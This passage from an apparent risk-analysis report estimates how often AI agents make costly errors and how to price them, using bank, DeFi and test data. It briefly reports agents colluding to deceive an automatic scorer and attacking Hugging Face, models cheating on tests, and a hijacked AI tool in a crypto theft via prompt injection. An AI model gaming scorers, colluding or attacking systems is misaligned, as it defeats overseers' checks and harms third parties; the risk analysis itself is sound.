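About one report in five describes a loss that would probably count as a serious error, but people choose what to report, so the share among all agent errors may differ. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, ten of them serious. If users report half of the serious errors and one in 50 of the rest, the public record will contain about 25 errors, five of them serious. Serious errors would then make up about 20% of reports but only 1% of all errors.

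Reporting can also be biased in the opposite direction. A programmer may readily post about a deleted folder, but a company that paid $1 million to a stranger has good reasons to keep quiet. Bank data give an idea of how many losses stay hidden. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) used confidential reports that large US banks file with the Federal Reserve, which contained 259,408 losses of at least $20,000. Two earlier studies relied on commercial databases built from public information, which held about 7,300 and 2,426 losses. The databases cover different banks and years, so the comparison is loose, but the confidential data contained about 35 times as many losses as the larger public database.

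Suppose outsiders learn only of the firm's errors that cost more than $100,000. If its Pareto losses have an α of 1.5, outsiders see one error in 32, and the average loss they see is $300,000 instead of $30,000. The undercount outweighs the inflated average, so the visible errors make up only 32% of the total loss. With an α of 1.1, they would make up 79%. Public reports are therefore a better guide to total losses when the tail is heavier, provided that the largest losses do become public.

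Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for overseeing agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The cases are still evidence that agents can do such damage. But they could have come from a million tasks or from ten billion, so the firm can't use them to estimate λ.

### Incidents compared with usage

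*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to account for usage by dividing an index of incidents by an index of how much people use frontier AI. It also recalculates the ratio after leaving out one or two component series at a time. If incidents grow more slowly than usage, the ratio falls, which would suggest that the technology is becoming safer to use.

An index of this kind can show a trend but not how often agents err, because it isn't measured in a unit such as errors per 10,000 tasks. It is also subject to the reporting bias, so if users grew tired of posting about familiar mistakes, the ratio would fall even if agents erred as often as before. Unless the index weights incidents by size, it counts a $10,000 error the same as a $10 million one.

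The same report infers that the worst possible incident is becoming more severe. Agents have become more accurate, but their consistency, robustness and predictability have improved more slowly than their capabilities. The report also points to the progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

The argument is plausible because people give more capable agents more important work, but the examples don't establish it. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, even if they all come from the same distribution. For Pareto losses, it grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of losses. According to the report, companies' spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If incidents also quadrupled, the worst one would typically be about 2.5 times as large at an α of 1.5, even if the distribution stayed the same.

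### When attackers hijack the agent

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft that is hard to classify in a count of agents' errors. According to Binance's own investigation, the attack took months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

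The theft is external fraud under the Basel categories, but it also fits the definition of a serious error because the hijacked agent took an action that caused a loss. When choosing between two agents, the label matters less than whether the other agent would have resisted the attack. If the attack would have worked on both, the loss cancels out of the comparison. If it would have worked on only one, the deployer should count the whole loss against that agent.

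Gray Swan's tests show that the ranking of models can change with the kind of error measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. However, those models cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm that receives invoices from strangers has reason to care about both results, but no published figure shows how to weigh them against each other.

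In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, nobody had hijacked the agents. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer, and some attacked Hugging Face's systems. When the direct victim is another company, as it was here, whether the deployer bears any of the loss depends on contracts and courts, and the amount may take years to settle.

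### What banks lost after investing in AI

McLemore and Mihov come closest to measuring AI's effect on a company's losses in dollars. They matched the loss records of 36 large US banking groups from 2010 to 2018 with the share of each group's staff who had AI skills, which other researchers had estimated from online résumés. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses per dollar of assets, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median group, which had $174 billion in assets.

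McLemore and Mihov tested in two ways whether banks hire AI experts because they are losing money. First, they used the universities from which each bank had recruited by 2010, before commercial interest in AI took off, to predict which banks could later hire AI staff easily. Higher predicted AI staffing was still linked to higher losses. Second, they found that losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff and then settled, whereas future hiring didn't predict present losses. This pattern suggests that adopting the technology has a temporary cost.

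A one standard deviation rise in AI staff was also associated with 22% to 30% more losses among the largest 10%, 5% and 1% of all losses relative to assets. Banks with weaker risk management suffered more. However, McLemore and Mihov measured risk management for only 17 of the 36 groups and assumed it did not change after 2013.

In the study, the largest 10% of losses averaged 0.002% of a bank's assets, and the largest 1% averaged 0.012%, six times as much. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the average in a group ten times rarer is 10^(1/α) times as large, so the tail exponent α would be about 1.3. Because the published averages are rounded, α could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5. In the firm's example, the average serious error would then cost between about $30,000 and $110,000, which is above the break-even price of $20,000.

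The firm should not rely heavily on this evidence. From 2010 to 2018, banks used AI mostly to make predictions, not to carry out tasks as agents do. The share of AI staff measures investment, not how many decisions a bank handed to software. External fraud, disputes with clients and regulators, and system failures accounted for the extra losses. In execution and processing, the category that would include misdirected payments, the link was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.176). With only 36 banks, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

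### Tails of cyber and cryptocurrency losses

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, provides financial services such as lending and currency exchange through programs on a blockchain. These programs move money automatically and often can't reverse a transfer, so they resemble payment agents more closely than most banking does. In *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, Bundi (2026) merged seven public databases into a record of 1,075 losses between February 2020 and May 2026, totalling $9.45 billion. The median loss was $0.5 million, the mean $8.8 million and the largest $624 million.

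Bundi fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses in each of seven sectors. In the four core sectors, the shape parameter ξ was between 0.61 and 0.75, so the tails were no heavier than those Moscadelli estimated for banks. In the other three, ξ was between 1.45 and 1.87, which implies an infinite mean. Bundi cites an earlier study of cyber incidents that estimated ξ at about 1.6. Since α = 1/ξ, this agrees with the α of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang list.

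Cyber and DeFi losses mostly come from attackers, who look for the largest sum they can reach. About 60% of Bundi's total came from outside attacks such as exploited code and stolen passwords. Setup mistakes by the services' own teams accounted for only $68 million, or 0.7%. An honest agent that misreads an invoice doesn't seek out the largest one, so a tail estimated from attacks probably overstates the tail of its errors. Attack data are much better suited to estimating losses from a hijacked agent.

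Honest errors can still be large, because automation repeats them faster than people can respond. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell misconfigured a price feed, which valued a token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Automated traders took $1.78 million within minutes. McLemore and Mihov mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour in 2012 because of a fault in a trading program.

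The table applies these shapes to the firm's own Pareto losses, whose average passes the break-even price when ξ is above 0.5.

| Source of the shape | ξ | Average serious error | Year with the cheap agent | Year with the expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFi lending, largest loss left out | 0.35 | $15,400 | $174,000 | $215,000 |
| DeFi investment services ("yield") | 0.61 | $25,600 | $276,000 | $226,000 |
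| DeFi lending | 0.75 | $40,000 | $420,000 | $240,000 |
| Large US banks, rough estimate | 0.78 | $45,000 | $470,000 | $245,000 |
| Cyber incidents | 1.6 | infinite without a bound | – | – |

Most rows favour the expensive agent, but the two lending rows differ only in whether they include the largest loss. Bundi had 207 lending losses and fitted the tail to the 21 largest. Leaving out the largest lowered ξ from 0.75 to 0.35, enough to reverse the firm's choice. The 95% interval for ξ in lending runs from −0.28, which would imply that losses have a maximum, to 1.50, which would imply an infinite mean. Bundi also compared the Pareto-type tail with a lognormal one and could not distinguish between them in any sector.

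The monthly counts of losses are more informative than their sizes. Losses clustered, and a Poisson distribution fitted poorly in five of the seven sectors, so a deployer should not assume that this kind of software makes independent errors.

Bundi's results also depend on a cap on the size of a single loss. For bridges, the services that move assets between blockchains, the 99.9% yearly loss is 32.5% of all the money in the sector if no single event can cost more than the largest service holds. Without that cap, the model gives a loss of 673 times all the money in the sector. A deployer can often find the largest sum its agent can reach by checking the agent's permissions, whereas ξ remained almost unknown even with 207 recorded losses.

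## Estimating catastrophic losses that have not yet happened

A firm choosing between two new agents usually has no losses of its own to study, and a short trial will probably contain no serious errors. The firm therefore has to work out how much it can infer from such a trial and whether other methods can supply the missing evidence.

### How many clean runs a low error rate takes

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs, each with the same chance p of a serious error, and makes none. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

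(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without an error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients who also receive a protective treatment all keep their hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. The firm is concerned with rates thousands of times lower, so it needs proportionally more runs.

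| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost with the cheap agent | Cost with the expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $540 | $5,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5,400 | $57,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $54,000 | $570,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $540,000 | $5.7 million |

After 1,000 runs without a serious error, the firm could still expect up to 300 serious errors a year. The firm would have to spend $570,000 to show that the expensive agent makes such an error less than once in 100,000 tasks, which is over three times the $180,000 that the cheap agent saves in a year.

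The expensive agent would probably also fail this test. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without an error. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. A test that allows errors must be longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying software trained by trial and error, lists the number of runs needed to rule out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence: 45 if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. At 95% confidence, the firm would need about 474,000 runs to allow the expensive agent one error, at a cost of $900,000.

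The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, because a fleet would need decades or centuries to cover the distance. Agents can run in parallel, so the firm's obstacle is money rather than time.

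The firm doesn't need to know the expensive agent's error rate that precisely. If the cheap agent makes ten serious errors a year, the break-even price of an error is $20,000 when the expensive agent makes one a year and $18,000 when it makes none. The $570,000 test would only show where the price lies between those two figures. If the expensive agent completed 60,000 runs without a serious error, at a cost of $114,000, the firm could put an upper limit on its rate of three errors per 60,000 tasks, or five a year, and an upper limit of $36,000 on the break-even price. The cheap agent's rate matters more and costs less to measure. Running that agent 300,000 times would cost $54,000 and produce about 30 serious errors, which would put its yearly number between about seven and 14.

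These calculations assume that the testers notice every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study with zero events to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If the firm's checks catch only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The runs must also be independent. All the runs in a week of testing use the same version of the model, so they cannot reveal a defect introduced by next month's update. The agent described earlier, with its 10% yearly chance of a defect that causes 100 errors, could complete any number of runs without error in a year when the defect is absent.

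### Testing a chain of mistakes step by step

Some serious errors need several mistakes in a row, and testing each mistake separately takes far fewer runs than testing the whole task. To pay an invoice into a stranger's account, for example, an agent might have to misread the account number, ignore a warning that it doesn't match the supplier's records, and release the payment. Testers could start the agent just before each step and count how often it goes wrong there. If the agent made no mistake in 46 tests of each step, the firm could say with 95% confidence, after 138 runs instead of 300,000, that the whole chain happens less than once in 100,000 tasks.

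*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. In its example, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. An agent that can save its work between attempts therefore needs much more testing.

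The saving holds only if the chance of a mistake at each step never exceeds the tested chance, whatever happened at earlier steps, and the tests do not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how this assumption can fail when one hidden condition, present with probability r, decides every attempt. Multiplying the test results for two stages would give a success probability of r², but the true probability is r. In the firm's case, a confusing supplier letter might make the agent misread the account number and dismiss the warning. If such a letter came with one invoice in 1,000 and caused all three mistakes, the agent would make 100 wrong payments a year, and 46 tests of each step would probably include no such letter.

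### Extrapolating from near failures

A test with no errors can still contain information about how close the agent came to making one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test input, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then proceed as follows:

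1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share of all inputs that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in deployment. The highest score to expect is ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

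Extreme value theory justifies the line because, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high level falls almost linearly as that level rises.

In an invented example, a firm finds that the riskiest invoice in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious error, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The line through these two points gives the following forecast.

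| Number of invoices | Chance of a serious error on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |

On this line, the riskiest 1,000 of a year's 100,000 invoices would together cause about one serious error every two years. If the firm ran its 1,000 test invoices once each, it would almost certainly see no errors.

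Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest request, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Their deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the test and deployment requests came from the same source.

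Measuring p is the expensive part. When the harmful answer was a fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues could calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each word. When many different answers counted as harmful, they had to sample 100 or sometimes 500 answers to each request. If the firm ran the expensive agent 100 times on each of 1,000 invoices, it would pay $190,000, and an invoice with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error would still go through all 100 runs without one about 90% of the time.

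### When the line points too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores must keep following a straight line out to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 uses a layout that the agent badly misreads. A year's work would include about ten of these invoices, but a test of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of including none, in which case the line would describe only the ordinary invoices.

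Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, using the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In one test, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment of 2,050 prompts. An offensive word does little financial damage, but the method gives no reason to expect better forecasts of wrong payments.

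Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Without restrictions, this can make the model more dangerous, because a model that fails often is easy to predict. In one run, the forecast improved but the highest chance that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore allow only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

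With this restriction, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simulated maze with traps, so the error itself shrank about eightfold and fourfold. Both settings were artificial, with rare inputs that the test usually missed. In the maze, ordinary training for better performance reduced the squared error by a factor of 15, so the special training had no advantage there until the researchers corrected the forecasts afterwards. A gentler version of the special training, applied to the real toxic prompts, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

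A deployer that rents an agent cannot train the underlying model, so only the provider could use this method. A simpler option for the firm is to collect unusual invoices on purpose and test the agent on them separately. This reduces uncertainty only about the rare kinds of input that somebody has thought to collect.

The firm can also search the inputs it already has for those most likely to hide a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each and then 150 times each. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts that looked safe after five runs, 16% later failed. Some of these may be false alarms, because the automatic judge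 agreed with a human on only 80% of answers and had 150 chances to misjudge each prompt.

Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program to rank the apparently safe prompts by their wording and their similarity to prompts that had already failed. The top tenth contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for a second model. Ranking helps a firm find dangerous invoices and route them to a clerk. But for estimating λ, running many different invoices once each is better than running a few repeatedly, because repeated runs give no information about the invoices left out.

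### Making rare errors common on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure how often an agent errs on a given input. The tester alters the agent so that it errs far more often, then corrects for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability that the original agent produces the run x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered agent does, then after k runs of the altered agent the estimated error rate is

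(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a run with a serious error and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q gives each error less weight the more the alteration favoured it.

Suppose the original agent errs on an input once in 100,000 runs, and the altered one errs once in ten. If the alteration made every error 10,000 times as likely, each error counts as 1/10,000 of an error. In 1,000 runs, the altered agent makes about 100 errors, so the original agent's estimated error rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. These runs cost $1,900 at the expensive agent's price. Seeing 100 errors from the original agent would take 10 million runs and cost $19 million.

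*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal scores for each possible next word. On small models, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than running the model many times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers. To make a model less safe, they added a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it wrote. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability around 1 in 10,000. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate error rate for one invoice is therefore a poor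 guide to the rate for the next, and the firm still has to extrapolate across invoices.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) went further by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for retraining. That figure comes from the setting that was easiest to check, in which the event was particular words appearing in the output. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

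Long tasks make the correction much harder because the ratio P/Q is a product over every token. If the altered agent were only 1% more likely to write each token of a 7,500-token run, the ratio for that run would be about 10⁻³². Small differences like this can make the weights vary so widely that a few runs determine the estimate. The altered agent may also rarely fail in one particular way. If it constantly misreads amounts but almost never falls for a forged invoice, nearly every set of test runs will contain no forged-invoice failures, and the estimate will usually be too low.

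Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The objection is stronger for an agent that can send payments than for a model that only writes text. As with training, the provider is better placed to run such tests than the deployer, who usually cannot alter the model or see all its probabilities.

### Comparing the tails of two agents

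A firm with a good estimate of how often each agent errs still doesn't know how large the errors will be. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculated how many observations it takes to tell two tails apart. When a researcher fits the generalised Pareto distribution to n extreme observations, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two systems, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each system needs about

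15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

extreme observations. For a difference of 0.10 and a ξ near 0, that is 1,570.

If every serious error counted as an extreme observation, the cheap agent would take 157 years to make that many in ordinary use, and the expensive one would take 1,570 years. Producing them in tests would cost about $2.8 million for the cheap agent and $298 million for the expensive one. For tails as heavy as those in the example (ξ = 0.5), the number of errors needed rises to about 3,500 per agent.

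Estimates of the tail parameter ξ can be misleading when the sample is small. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou measured the toxicity of a small model's answers with and without random noise in its inputs. The 100 most toxic answers in each condition gave a ξ of 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and both estimates passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009.

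Even those larger samples were misleading, because the toxicity scores could not exceed 1 and some answers clustered just below that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, ξ was close to 0 for some models and slightly negative for others, and the heavy tails disappeared. A firm should therefore not estimate the tail of its dollar losses from a benchmark that grades harm from 0 to 1.

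Zhou proposes that researchers set their requirements for comparing ξ between two systems before collecting data. The systems must be practically equal in their average and in the average of their worst tenth, so that the comparison tests whether ξ adds anything to those figures. Each system also needs enough extreme observations, a curve that fits them, and an estimate of ξ that stays stable when the threshold moves. The difference in ξ must then exceed 0.10, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. No pair of the four models Zhou tested met all these requirements. A true difference of exactly 0.10 would pass less than half the time even with 1,570 observations.

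If the two agents share one severity distribution, as in the original example, the firm only needs to know whether ξ is above 0.5, above which the average error costs more than the break-even price. It doesn't have to compare tails. Ten years with the cheap agent would produce about 100 errors. If the true ξ were 0.5, the firm's 95% interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.79, which corresponds to an average cost per error of between $13,000 and $48,000. A decade of losses could therefore be too little data to choose between the agents.

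Ahn and Kim study how to divide a fixed number of test runs among several systems. Their method estimates ξ for each system from the average logarithm of how far its large losses exceed a threshold. It updates these estimates as results arrive and assigns later runs to the systems where they would most reduce the chance of choosing the wrong one. They recommend first removing systems with unacceptable average losses, then ranking the rest by their tails.

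With many candidates, this method can avoid wasting runs on clearly worse systems. With only two, an equal split needs at most about twice as many runs as the best possible split, so the firm would gain little. The method also assumes that every run produces a loss, as a simulated car crash might, but the firm would have to pay for 100,000 tasks to get one loss from its expensive agent.

### Borrowed loss distributions

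When direct evidence about severity is scarce, a firm can borrow a distribution from a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these lookalike distributions and describes two ways to use them. In one, the firm assumes that the AI system behaves like the process it replaces, then re-estimates the distribution as records arrive and checks whether it still fits. In the other, the firm keeps the existing process's distribution for most events but adds a small probability ε of an event from a much heavier tail. Experts choose both ε and the tail's shape ξ. Perrier's examples are simulations of a logistics business, so they show how the method works but not whether borrowed distributions predict real AI losses.

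The firm might start from the wrong payments its clerks have made, which lost, say, $15,000 on average. It could then assume that the losses from a small share of an agent's errors follow a Pareto distribution starting at $100,000. The table gives the average loss per serious error under different expert opinions.

| Share of errors from the heavy tail (ε) | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.67 | ξ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
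| 1% | $16,850 | $17,850 | $18,850 |
| 2% | $18,700 | $20,700 | $22,700 |
| 5% | $24,250 | $29,250 | $34,250 |

With a ξ of 0.67, the cheap agent is the better choice if an expert estimates that 1% of errors are large, and the expensive agent is better if the estimate is 2%. Few experts could defend an estimate that precise, and experience would not settle the question soon. The cheap agent takes ten years to make 100 errors. Among those 100, a 2% share would produce at most one large error 40% of the time, and a 1% share would produce two or more 26% of the time. The borrowed distribution is still useful because it shows the firm which assumption decides the outcome.

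The firm's own invoices may be a better source. If an agent is equally likely to misdirect any invoice, the amounts at risk have the same distribution as the amounts on the firm's 100,000 invoices a year. The largest 5% would be enough to estimate ξ to within about 0.04. But the agent may be worse at unusual invoices, which could also be the largest. A misread decimal comma can turn a $2,500 invoice into a $250,000 payment, an amount that isn't in the invoice records.

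### What a sandbox leaves out

Most of these tests take place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems an agent would use, where its mistakes do no harm. A sandbox run can show that an agent sent $250,000 to the wrong account, but in a real deployment the firm's loss would be that amount minus whatever it recovered, plus the cost of fixing the error and any penalties.

Running more tests doesn't reveal the missing quantities, because they depend on people and institutions outside the test, such as the clerk who notices the error, the bank that recalls the money, and the court that decides whether a customer gets compensation. The firm could learn more about recovery by sending a small payment to an account it controls and timing how long its staff take to notice and recall it. It could also ask its bank how often recalls succeed after an hour, a day and a week.

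## Putting a price on a loss distribution

A firm that knew both agents' loss distributions exactly would still have to reduce each to a figure it could compare with the $180,000 saving. It can do this in several ways, which may rank the agents differently. The clearest test is a tail exponent α of 2, where the average serious error costs $20,000 and both agents cost $220,000 a year on average.

| Yearly loss from serious errors, α = 2 | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
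|---|---|---|
| Average | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Value at risk, 99.9% level | $1.2 million | $336,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 99.9% level | $2.2 million | $652,000 |

### The average loss

The average yearly loss is the right price for a deployer that could easily pay for the worst year and runs many unrelated risks, because its good and bad years tend to cancel out. A company with $10 billion in assets has little reason to care that the cheap agent costs it $1.2 million once in a thousand years. At an α of 2, it could pick either agent. The average loss of two departments together is also the sum of their separate averages, even if one defect hits both.

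A smaller deployer can't rely on the average loss alone. The steady agent and the erratic one have the same average, but the erratic agent's rare $5.01 million error would bankrupt a firm with $2 million in reserves.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is the amount of money that would cover a firm's losses in all but its worst years. It doesn't depend on the size of losses above that amount, so it stays finite even if the average loss is infinite, but it can also leave out a rare catastrophic loss. Suppose an agent has a 0.08% chance each year of making a single $1 million error and makes no other errors. Its value at risk at the 99.9% level is zero, because 99.92% of years have no losses.

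Value at risk can also make pooling look risky when it isn't. If two departments each use this agent, each has a value at risk of zero. But if their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 0.16%, so their combined value at risk is $1 million. A manager could therefore reduce the reported value at risk to zero by splitting the contract between two subsidiaries.

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 that a sensible measure of risk should meet four conditions, and they called a measure that meets them coherent:

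- If one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of $1,000 raises the risk by $1,000.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk fails the last condition, as the two-department example shows, while expected shortfall meets all four. The worst 0.1% of years for one department consist of 0.08% that cost $1 million and 0.02% that cost nothing, so its expected shortfall is $800,000. For both departments together, expected shortfall is just over $1 million, well below the $1.6 million sum of their separate shortfalls.

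Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than value at risk because it averages over losses that a firm has rarely seen. Far out in a Pareto tail with index α, it is about α/(α − 1) times the value at risk. That factor is 1.5 at an α of 3, 2 at an α of 2, and 11 at an α of 1.1. At an α of 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite unless the firm puts an upper bound on its losses. A firm that uses value at risk should still examine the losses beyond the chosen level.

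### A yearly charge for capital

Neither measure can be added directly to a running cost. The firm will not lose $1.2 million in a typical year, but it has to keep that much available to survive a year when it does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, describes how banks handle this for loans. Banks build the average loss into the interest they charge and hold capital against the gap between the average and a high quantile, set at 99.9% in the Basel formula.

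The firm's gap is about $1 million with the cheap agent and $316,000 with the expensive one. The yearly cost is what that money could have earned elsewhere, or what the firm would pay to borrow it. At 10%, that cost is $100,000 for the cheap agent and about $32,000 for the expensive one.

| Yearly charge on capital | Year with the cheap agent | Year with the expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $220,000 | $220,000 |
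| 5% | $270,000 | $236,000 |
| 10% | $320,000 | $252,000 |
| 15% | $370,000 | $267,000 |
| 20% | $420,000 | $283,000 |

With no charge the two agents tie, so any charge favours the expensive agent. A 10% charge makes a difference of about $68,000 a year, so the cheap agent would have to save about $248,000 in running costs, instead of $180,000, to be worth choosing.

If the tail is lighter, the cheap agent starts with an advantage that the charge has to overcome.

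| Tail exponent α | Average yearly saving with the cheap agent | Extra capital it needs | Charge at which the agents cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | $115,000 | 39% |
| 2.5 | $30,000 | $240,000 | 12.5% |
| 2 | none | $684,000 | 0% |
| 1.5 | –$90,000 | $3.6 million | none: the cheap agent always costs more |

At an α of 3, no ordinary cost of capital would change the choice. At 2.5, the choice depends on whether the firm's cost of capital is 10% or 15%. With a 10% charge, the agents cost the same at an α of about 2.4, which lowers the break-even average cost of a serious error from $20,000 to $17,000. This change is modest compared with the uncertainty in α.

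The charge also depends on arbitrary choices. If the firm wanted to survive 99 years in 100 instead of 999 in 1,000, the difference between the agents at a 10% charge would shrink from $68,000 to roughly $22,000. If it kept the 999-in-1,000 target but measured capital by expected shortfall instead of value at risk, the difference would double to about $137,000. A firm may also already hold reserves, such as $2 million for fires, thefts and lawsuits. The same money can cover the agent's errors, because these disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year. Charging the agent for a separate $1 million would then overstate its cost.

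### Small firms and the risk of ruin

Under the third condition for coherence, a loss of $10 million is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $1 million. For a firm with $5 million in assets, the larger loss is far more than ten times as bad, because it ends the business. Economists describe this with expected utility. They assign each level of wealth a value that rises more slowly as wealth grows, then average that value over the possible outcomes.

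A common choice for the value is the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a firm uses the erratic agent and loses $100,000 in 98% of years and $5.1 million in the other 2%, which averages $200,000 a year. This risk is as bad as a certain loss of about $204,000 if the firm has $60 million, and about $318,000 if it has $6 million. The larger firm should therefore pay up to about $4,000 a year extra for the steady agent, and the smaller firm up to about $118,000, so two deployers with identical loss estimates might sensibly choose different agents.

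Logarithmic utility becomes useless when a loss could take everything. It falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a firm with $5 million would accept any expense to avoid the erratic agent, whereas real firms accept small risks of bankruptcy every day. A more practical rule is to set the highest yearly chance of ruin the owners will accept, reject any agent that exceeds it, and choose the cheapest of the rest.

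Suppose the firm has $1 million to cover errors and accepts a one in 1,000 chance of ruin each year. At an α of 2, the cheap agent would exhaust the money about once in 640 years and the expensive agent about once in 9,600, so the rule excludes the cheap agent. With $2 million, the cheap agent would exhaust the money about once in 3,200 years and would pass. The rule is crude because it treats an agent just inside the limit as safe and one just outside it as unacceptable.

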